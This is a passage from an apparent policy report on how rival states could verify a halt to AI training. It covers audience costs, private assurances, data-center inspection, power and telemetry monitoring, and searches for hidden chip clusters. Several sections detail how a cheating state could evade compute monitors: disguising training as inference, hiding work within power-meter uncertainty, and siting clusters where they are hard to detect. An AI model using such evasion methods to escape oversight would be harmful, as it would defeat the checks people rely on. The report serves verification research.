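The experiment by Levy and colleagues is closer to the case of a halt because it also tested a promise not to act. They recruited 2,226 people online between June and August 2014 and randomly assigned them to six versions of the invasion story. The table gives the share who approved of how the president handled the situation. It compares each broken promise with the version that had the same outcome, troops sent or not sent.

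| What the president did | Approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% | – |
| Threatened to send troops, then didn't | 29% | −22 |
| The same, citing new information | 65% | +14 |
| Threatened to send troops and did | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | −12 |
| The same, citing new information | 51% | −2 |

The president lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, a little over half the loss for abandoning a threat. When the president cited new information and military advice, the loss shrank to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

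Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why respondents penalized the president less for breaking a promise to stay out than for backing down from a threat to send troops. First, respondents who read nothing about new information were 8 points more likely to assume the president had some when he broke the promise than when he backed down. Second, they may have taken the promise to apply only "at this time", whereas the threat specified exactly what would trigger it. A government can address the second by wording its promise more precisely.

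Even the 12-point penalty may not be dependable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who abandoned a threat, but they supported one who broke a promise to stay out just as much as one who had been consistent. The two results could differ by chance, or because American opinion changed in the seven years between them. Either way, a rival would be unwise to rely heavily on this kind of penalty.

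Researchers also disagree about why voters punish leaders. In Levy and colleagues' follow-up questions, worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained more of the disapproval than doubts about the president's competence did. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), by a co-author of a different study, reports that voters in that study cared more about whether the leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation, which suggests that earlier research had overestimated audience costs. If voters care mainly about competence, a leader whose secret program produced a large lead might not suffer much from its exposure.

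### Restarting to stay ahead of a rival

Suppose a newspaper reveals that the invented state's hidden cluster has been training a model throughout the halt. The leader says that intelligence reports showed the rival was about to cheat, and that the generals agreed the country could not fall behind. Almost the same excuse reduced the penalty to 2 points in Levy and colleagues' experiment. In a smaller follow-up survey, citing either new intelligence or the agreement of military experts was enough on its own to soften the public's reaction.

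As a rough conversion, if a 22-point fall in approval corresponds to the penalty of 150, a 12-point fall corresponds to about 82 and a 2-point fall to about 14. Since the gain from cheating is 100, neither of the smaller penalties would deter the leader even if detection were certain. Political damage is unlikely to be proportional to lost approval, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are consistent with Patell and Guest's doubt that American voters would punish such a breach.

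The presidents in the experiments changed course openly, though, whereas this leader lied for months, possibly in signed reports. Reagan's fall in the polls suggests that voters can react strongly to a secret policy that contradicts a public one. But his secret policy was selling weapons to a government that most Americans detested, which would have been unpopular even if he had announced it.

How harshly the public would judge a secret restart would depend largely on why people had wanted the halt. If they supported it because they feared that the models were dangerous, the restart would have exposed them to that danger without their knowledge, and "we had to stay ahead" would be a weak defense. If they saw the halt mainly as a bargain with the rival, they would excuse almost any breach given evidence that the rival was cheating. A leader who wants the promise to bind should therefore give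 the domestic reasons for it at the start, because those reasons will still apply if relations with the rival get worse.

### Doubts from history

Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders generally avoided threats that committed them unambiguously, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about the Cuban missile crisis. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) summarizes his work as finding that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

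The usual reply is that large audience costs would rarely show up in the historical record, because a leader who expected severe punishment for backing down would either not make the threat or carry it out. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that this problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. They tried to get around it by using a statistical model to estimate each country's audience costs separately, instead of assuming that democracies have higher ones.

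If the reply is correct and leaders avoid public promises that they expect to be punished for breaking, then a leader's willingness to promise a halt publicly is evidence that the leader intends to keep it. This works only if the leader also expects to be caught, because a leader who is confident that the hidden cluster will stay hidden can make the promise without intending to keep it.

Snyder and Borghard's point about unambiguous commitments also applies here. Governments like to keep their options open, so a halting government will be tempted to qualify its promise so heavily that no one could easily accuse it of breaking it. The rival could learn something from those qualifications. A leader who refuses to name a compute limit or a reporting date may just be cautious, but has avoided the parts of the promise that would be most embarrassing to break.

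### Audiences abroad

An audience cost can reassure a rival only if the rival notices it. In an October 2025 experiment on 1,404 American adults, Takei and colleagues tested whether outsiders see such costs. The respondents read about a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over an American military base, and estimated whether that country's people would approve of their leader. They expected approval to be 28.6 points lower if the leader made a threat and backed down than if the leader had made no threat. So ordinary people do seem to recognize audience costs in other countries, but the experiment didn't test the intelligence officers and ministers who would judge a halt, or how people judge threats in a real crisis.

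Foreign governments can also penalize a state for breaking its promises. Patell and Guest argue that a state with a record of restraint is easier to believe, partly because it has a reputation to lose. They cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei, published in 2025, as evidence that such penalties can make assurances credible. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that this would break the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

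Learning of the broken commitment reduced the share of respondents who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small loss of credibility. In both cases, respondents remained about as willing to work with the government.

This matters for a halt because the countries best able to punish a state that cheats may be its allies. An American ally that makes chip factory equipment could hurt the United States far more than an adversary that sells it nothing. If people forgive allies more readily, as the difference between China and Japan suggests, those countries may be the least inclined to act. A penalty that trading partners have written into an agreement in advance would be more dependable than their disapproval after a violation.

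### Whether autocracies can bind themselves

Fearon's argument seems to put autocracies at a disadvantage, since their citizens can't vote a leader out. Jessica Weeks challenged this in 2008, arguing that in many autocracies a group of senior party members or generals can remove the leader. The leader's commitments should be credible if this group has reason to punish a broken one, can coordinate to do so, and is visible enough for foreigners to see the danger to the leader. Weeks analyzed military disputes and found that most kinds of autocracy were no worse than democracies at generating audience costs.

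Ordinary citizens in autocracies seem to disapprove of empty threats too. Takei and colleagues cite experiments in China and Russia that found this disapproval. Their own American respondents predicted that backing down would lower a democratic leader's approval by 27.1 points and a dictator's by 30.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The respondents also rated the two leaders' threats as about equally credible.

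Weeks's argument applies less well to a secret AI program than to a military dispute. The senior officials who could remove the leader are also the people most likely to know about the hidden site and to have approved it, so they would have no reason to punish the breach. The people who might object are outside this group, and censorship could keep them from finding out. An autocracy's promise would therefore be most credible if a faction with real power opposed the program and had access to its records, but a foreign government would struggle to confirm this.

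The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has described another mechanism in China, where the government can allow or prevent nationalist protests during a dispute with another country. Allowing them makes it harder for the government to give way, because protests are risky to stop once they have grown. Preventing them suggests that it wants to cooperate. The government allowed protests after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

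This mechanism works better for threats than for a halt. Nationalist crowds would be more likely to demand that China resume its AI program than keep it stopped. Beijing could silence critics of a halt to show that it was willing to take some political risk, but it would still be free to restart the program.

### When a private assurance works better

All of this assumes that leaders make their promises in public. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, though they think consistent messages over a long period still provide some evidence. Regular private talks also let a state find out whether its rival believes it, and give a new government a chance to renew its predecessor's assurances.

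Others think private signals can be stronger than this. Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that a private threat can work as well as a public one, because the other side can give way without humiliating itself in front of its own people. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that even covert action can signal resolve credibly, because it uses up resources, risks escalation and would embarrass the government if it came out. On their account, a private message that involved no such sacrifice or risk would still not be credible.

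The Cuban missile crisis supports the case for private promises as well as public ones. On October 27, 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided that Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The United States removed them by the following April. President Kennedy could hardly have made this offer publicly without seeming to abandon an ally. The Soviet Union could check whether the missiles were gone, and could have published the offer if they weren't.

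A state that has halted a secret AI program might do better to tell its rival privately, for similar reasons. The state's own public may not know about the program the rival suspects, and announcing it could prompt other countries to start their own. The rival might also be more willing to slow its own work if neither government had to be seen to yield. And a private message can include details the state would never publish, such as where the site is, when work stopped and how many chips are there.

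Those details can make the message risky to fake. In the invented case, the rival may already have found the site with the 100,000 chips, and the state can't be sure either way. If the state privately discloses the site, the rival can compare the disclosure with its own intelligence. If the state sends a list that leaves the site out, it risks being caught in a lie. That risk is only as large as the chance that the rival already knows about the site, so a private list reassures a rival with good intelligence much more than one that is guessing.

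A private promise carries no domestic penalty, since voters can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard about. A later government might not feel bound by it, or might not know it exists. The state could recover some of the penalty by agreeing privately to announce the halt within six months. If it missed the date, the rival could publish the site's location and the agreement.

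## Opening the declared data centers to checks

Whether a state reveals its halt publicly or privately, it will probably have to list some sites, and the rival can ask to see them. First, the state lists its buildings and chips. Inspectors then count and tag a sample, and both sides record how much power the sites normally use and how much network traffic they carry. Finally, the state either switches the chips off under seal or keeps them running under monitoring. These checks won't find a site that the state left off its list.

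### What to disclose in the first week

Suppose for simplicity that the invented state's million H100-equivalents are all actual H100s, eight to a server, in ten data centers. Within a week of announcing the halt, the state could hand over:

- the address, owner and users of each data center, with floor plans
- the serial number and position of each of the 990,000 chips installed in 123,750 servers
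- the serial numbers and whereabouts of the other 10,000 chips, which are in storage, in transit or under repair
- every power line and backup generator, with a year of meter readings
- every network connection that leaves a building
- a log of the jobs that the chips have run since January 1, with the chips and hours each job used

A data center operator needs most of these records anyway, to bill customers and replace broken parts. Some of them will be secret, and the state may want to hold back the job log until the two sides agree on how to protect it. In the meantime, the state can give the rival a hash of the log, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the log's contents. Changing even one entry would change the hash, so the state couldn't rewrite the log later without the rival noticing.

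Inspectors should also visit the warehouses and repair shops that hold the 10,000 loose chips. These chips are only 1% of the fleet, but a state that had hidden a chip could easily claim it was out for repair.

### Counting and tagging a sample

Governments could start inspecting declared data centers immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which foreign inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

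Inspectors can check a random sample from the state's list instead of counting all million chips. The two governments both contribute to the random number that selects the sample, so neither can steer the choice. The state stops moving hardware, and teams visit every data center and warehouse at the same time, so that nobody can show them the same chips twice. For each chip in the sample, a team opens the server, compares the serial number with the list and attaches a tag that breaks if anyone removes it.

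If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors check *k* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same formula for sampling records of computing work. Applied to the invented state's chips, it gives:

| Share missing | Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
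|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |

Checking 299 randomly chosen chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so a state with ten million chips would require about the same sample. Raising the chance to 99% takes 459 chips, which ten teams could check in about three working days if each chip takes half an hour.

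A 1% standard is fairly loose, though, because ten thousand missing H100s could reach the declaration's limit of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Sampling is also much better at detecting a missing training cluster than a missing server. Eight chips might be enough to run a finished model, and a 95% chance of noticing that they were missing would require a sample of about 312,000.

Honest mistakes can look like violations. Suppose 0.5% of the entries are wrong because technicians swapped chips without updating the records. In a sample of 1,000, inspectors should expect about 5 discrepancies from an honest state and about 15 from a state that has also removed 1% of its chips. If they treat 10 or more as a violation, they will wrongly accuse the honest state about 3% of the time and miss the dishonest one about 7% of the time.

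Inspectors should also pick racks at random in each hall and check that every chip in them is on the list. Otherwise the state could pass the count while keeping unlisted chips in the same building. If some chips are much faster than others, the sample should favor the faster ones, because missing one of them leaves more computing power hidden.

### Recording a baseline

Next, inspectors put their own meters on every power line and record how much data crosses each network link. A couple of weeks of readings would show how weekdays differ from weekends. During that time the state runs known workloads. It leaves some chips idle, uses others for ordinary inference, and briefly runs a small training job to test whether the instruments detect it. The declaration allows small training runs, so the test would not break the halt.

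Inspectors can use the baseline to work out how far power use should fall if the state then switches the chips off, or to recognize permitted work if it keeps them running.

### Switching the chips off under seal

In a sealed shutdown, the operator stops all jobs and cuts power to the servers while inspectors watch. The inspectors seal the circuit breakers, unplug and seal the network cables, and leave meters and cameras running. They return at unpredictable times to check the seals and a new sample of tags. American and Russian monitors used seals in a similar way at closed plutonium reactors.

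A sealed hall still needs power for lighting, cameras and some ventilation, so the meters won't read zero. If inspectors allowed 1% of the original 1.3 gigawatts for these, the 13 megawatts would be enough to run 10,000 H100s. Inspectors should therefore meter the servers' circuits separately and allow no power on them.

Suitable cameras are hard to buy. The tamper-proof cameras that the IAEA uses are not sold commercially, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper identifies an ordinary security camera with some built-in protection against tampering. But it found no confirmation that this camera records the time and place of each image, and a picture of a dark hall is weak evidence if nobody can prove when it was taken.

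Even so, a shutdown is the easiest kind of halt to confirm. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats shutdown as the fallback wherever monitoring leaves too much doubt, provided someone continuously checks that the hardware stays off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the research in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers, because the tools for monitoring running chips aren't ready.

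Chips under seal can't do any useful work. If the invented state's $25 billion worth of chips stay useful for five years, each year under seal wastes about $5 billion of their value and saves about $700 million in electricity. The ministries and hospitals that relied on the chips also have to manage without them. Although the seals would make a restart visible, they would hardly slow it down.

### Keeping the chips running

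A state that keeps its chips running must show that they are doing only inference or permitted training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The table applies them to a data center that inspectors already know about.

| Layer | What it could show at a declared site | Main weakness |
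|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs the chips ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices on network links | Whether the data sent between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computation | Needs sensors and a separate data center that both sides trust |
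| Whistleblower programs | Whether staff know of forbidden work | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whether secret evidence contradicts the declaration | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. At a known site, for example, a technician who replaces failed chips could tell an interviewer which halls had been busy. A state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Several groups published tests of those technical layers in 2026.

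### Reports from the chips themselves

Nvidia's data center chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. They taught a program to recognize training from the readings, without seeing the AI model or its data. The program was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not seen before.

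The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If inspectors checked each of the million declared chips once, and all of the chips were doing permitted work, the inspectors would get about 30,000 false alarms. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could lower that number by looking for many chips flagged at the same time.

The bigger problem is that the operator's own software collects the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware protection prevents this, but suitable protection does not exist yet. A stronger on-chip system would refuse to start unapproved software, keep a log of what the chip ran, and sign the log with a secret key stored on the chip. The two governments would then have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. For instance, China might not want an American company's product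 reporting on its data centers.

The same kind of key could show where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

### Devices on the network links

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world. It changes the features of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing. It then calculates a hash of the contents and sends the inspectors only the hash, while the state stores the contents. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the state has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.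 Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching a state that had misreported 0.1% of all its records.

The device splits the light in the optical fibers so that the state can see everything that goes to the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device makes it hard to send the results of hidden work out through the cables, but it doesn't stop the work, and someone could still carry a model out on a hard drive. The design therefore also depends on physical monitoring of the building.

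A cruder option is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's input and output text, but not the far larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the state's code.

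The invented state's million chips would form about 7,800 such groups, and at normal training efficiency each group would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. That would seriously hinder training a large new model, but a group could still give an existing model a few more days of reinforcement learning. This would break the promise if the model was already close to the declared limit.

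### Measuring power

Power readings can reveal training because training, unlike inference, updates the model's weights. Updating mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use dips recognizably during each update.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates into long stretches of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for a dip in power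 raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A program that learns to recognize training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program to recognize only permitted work and flag everything else. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of training, including five disguised kinds. When the chip alternated between training and inference, the program detected all 188 stretches of training, typically within three seconds.

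This method depends on the baseline recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the program raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would notice the problem. But the program could miss later training, with no sign that anything was wrong, if the recordings secretly included training. Running a known training job exposes only some of these failures, so inspectors would have to control what runs while they record the baseline.

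The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a million chips, each with its own sensor, would set off about 114,000 false alarms an hour. The test also involved only one chip running a very small model.

Meters on a building's main power supply would be far cheaper to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program to follow this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program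 still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%.

These results come from a simulated data center, since the researchers had no readings from a real one. The main training run accounted for 90% of the simulated computing load. A run that used a small part of a large site would be harder to detect, so inspectors would want a meter on each hall or row of servers.

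### What a fall from 1.3 gigawatts would show

If the declared sites' power fell from 1.3 gigawatts to a few megawatts, and the meters covered every supply line and generator, the rival could be confident that the chips in those buildings had stopped running. But the meters wouldn't show whether the chips were still there. Moving 100,000 of them to another site would lower the reading by 130 megawatts, and so would switching them off, so inspectors need the tags and cameras to tell the difference.

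A fall to 650 megawatts would be much more ambiguous. Half the chips might be off, or all of them might be running at a lower speed, at which they use less energy for each operation. The relationship is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only the total. The operator can change the energy per operation by choosing different chip speeds or number formats, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading. A cheat can use this uncertainty to hide extra work:

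hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of possible energy per operation + range of possible overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the state declares 100 operations, each could use from 1 to 1.2 units of energy, and inspectors know the overhead exactly. The state does the declared work with as little energy as possible and saves 20 units. If a hidden operation uses 0.8 units, the state can perform 25 of them without the total looking suspicious.

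In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a shorter format that runs faster. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule they designed to keep energy use the same hid work equal to at least 41%. If the 41% figure also held for the invented state, the hidden work could pass 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours, no slower than the whole fleet doing normal training.

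A power meter is more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount. The rhythm and dips in power use can reveal training even when the total energy does not, and re-running the declared work narrows the uncertainty about the total.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The state logs the model, inputs, outputs and chips used for every job. It gives the inspectors hashes of these records so that it can't alter them later. The inspectors choose some records at random, and a data center that both sides trust reruns those jobs and compares the results. For permitted training, the state saves copies of the model at intervals, and the trusted data center checks that the declared code and data produce each copy from the one before. The inspectors then add up the verified chip-hours to see whether enough are left over for a forbidden run.

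Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order gives a slightly different answer. A cheating state could once blame any mismatch on this rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated inference matched exactly if the verifier knew the chip model, the software, and how many requests the chip was processing together. The main exception was a few routines for models with compressed weights. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the trusted data center may not need identical hardware.

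The data center that repeats the work may not need to be large either. A run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 0.08% of the invented state's chip-hours in a year. By the sampling formula, a random sample of about 3,800 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. If each piece of work used eight chips, repeating the sampled work would take about 30,000 chip-hours, which a data center with 300 chips could finish in just over four days.

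Two rival governments would have to trust the same data center, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Both would have to inspect the chips and software, without either getting the chance to copy the other's models. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need ways to detect code and data that a state has designed to pass a partial re-run.

Re-running can confirm that the declared work gives the declared results, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else in the same hour, so Baker and colleagues pair re-running with sensors. In the A100 study, the hidden work that a power meter could miss fell to 5.9% of capacity under the most favorable combination of extra checks, which included re-running the declared work at known chip settings. For the invented state, that is still equivalent to 59,000 chips at full speed, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in two days.

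### How long the tools would take to build

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. They assume fairly unfavorable conditions, including fast progress in algorithms and training that can easily be split across many small sites, so a simpler halt may be verifiable sooner than they estimate.

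Estimates for individual devices are shorter. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that developers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The tests published in 2026, though, still used single chips, servers of up to eight chips, and simulated data centers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the field as a small group of engineers.

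A demonstration also falls far short of a million protected sensors that have withstood a determined government's attempts to defeat them. A state that halted its program this winter would have to rely mainly on counting, seals, cameras and interviews.

### Sealing most sites and monitoring the rest

The state could seal only the data centers it doesn't need. If its essential services need 200,000 chips, for example, it could seal eight of its ten data centers and keep the other two running. Even with the best combination of checks in the A100 study, the power meters could miss the equivalent of 11,800 chips at full speed, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten days. That is better than two days but far too short to rely on meters alone, so the running sites would also need data limits between groups of chips and regular interviews with staff.

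The state could make monitoring easier by giving up even permitted training for the first few months. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips were running inference on approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that such checks could support a pause on training, but warns against putting all or most of the effort into them. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. If the state wanted to resume small training runs, it could do so at one of the two open sites. Inspectors could try out the harder checks there while the other eight sites stayed sealed.

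## Ruling out a second, hidden project

Even if the inspectors carry out all these checks perfectly and find nothing wrong, the 100,000 chips that the rival suspects the invented state of hiding may still be running somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undeclared work. A state can use a declared cluster for something it doesn't report, or it can run an undeclared cluster, either in a separate building or behind a locked door in a known data center. A state that cheats will choose the route on which it is less likely to be caught, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating at declared clusters but only 30% at hidden ones, a sensible cheat would use a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught, even if declared clusters had better seals and meters.

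A single photograph of a hidden data hall would prove a state's declaration incomplete, but confirming that the declaration is complete means ruling out hidden halls in every building in the country, and perhaps in some abroad. The rival therefore has to combine several kinds of search. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would probably have found a hidden hall if one existed.

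### Counting chips from the factory

AI chips are hard to make, which helps anyone trying to count them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In principle, a rival could start with the number of chips a state has acquired and subtract:

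unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips declared

The estimate of hidden chips is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors matter. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimates, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had identified the facilities that house about 3 million of them, or 15%, and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The 15% is low because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is ten times the size of the cluster in the invented case.

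Bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category, which inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, enough for the whole hidden cluster, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

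Customs records can reveal some of this trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is comparable to the purchase the rival fears. But Epoch published this finding in September 2026, when some of the servers could have been running for well over a year.

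A government with the manufacturers' serial numbers could count chips far more accurately than researchers working from public documents. If it also tracked every new chip from the factory, it would only have to search for chips that existed before the halt. There could still be many of these, because states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, as Barnett warns. A state that makes its own chips would also control the production records.

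The count has to become more precise as production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one supplier's shipments of one chip family match the hidden cluster's computing power in less than five days.

### What satellites can find

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment often reveals a data center. The table combines the power figure used throughout the invented case with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the smaller sites.

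| H100-equivalents | Power for the servers | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Large halls, a substation or rows of generators, extensive cooling |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant at a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

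A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Sites with fewer chips have ordinary-looking equipment, and there are more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

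Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They base this figure on one test, in which a program written by Joshua Clymer detected every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

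The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious. In it, a trained imagery analyst found satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. The two assessments are compatible, since recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. In the study's example from Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, construction yards for a planned 100-megawatt data center were visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project, but the analyst already knew where to look.

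Infrared images could help, because a roof can hide equipment more easily than it can hide heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to detect heat from data halls and chillers, but leaves testing to future research.

Finding a building also doesn't reveal who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, companies sometimes keep their data center rental arrangements secret.

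### Powering and cooling 100,000 chips

If the hidden chips were in one purpose-built site, the site would look something like half of xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips and a planned power supply of about 300 megawatts. Colossus has three substations, rows of gas turbines, cooling towers and chillers. In 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 turbines there, although xAI had permission for only 15.

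An electricity company's records would also show a steady load of 130 megawatts, but not whether the customer was an AI project. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that some American cryptocurrency mines can draw as much as 500 megawatts. The rival would need the state's electricity companies to cooperate, and the state could keep the project out of their records by generating its own power.

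A military base would be a good place to hide a second cluster. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A naval base with a similar reactor could power the whole cluster without a new transmission line or regular deliveries of gas, and could cool it with seawater. It would already have guards, closed airspace and staff with clearances. A rival might still notice the construction or the warm water, but many of the usual clues would be missing or have an innocent explanation.

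More efficient chips would make the site harder to find, wherever it is. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold improvement in performance per watt each year. At that rate, with chips five years newer than the H100, the whole cluster would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the level at which Clymer's program began to fail.

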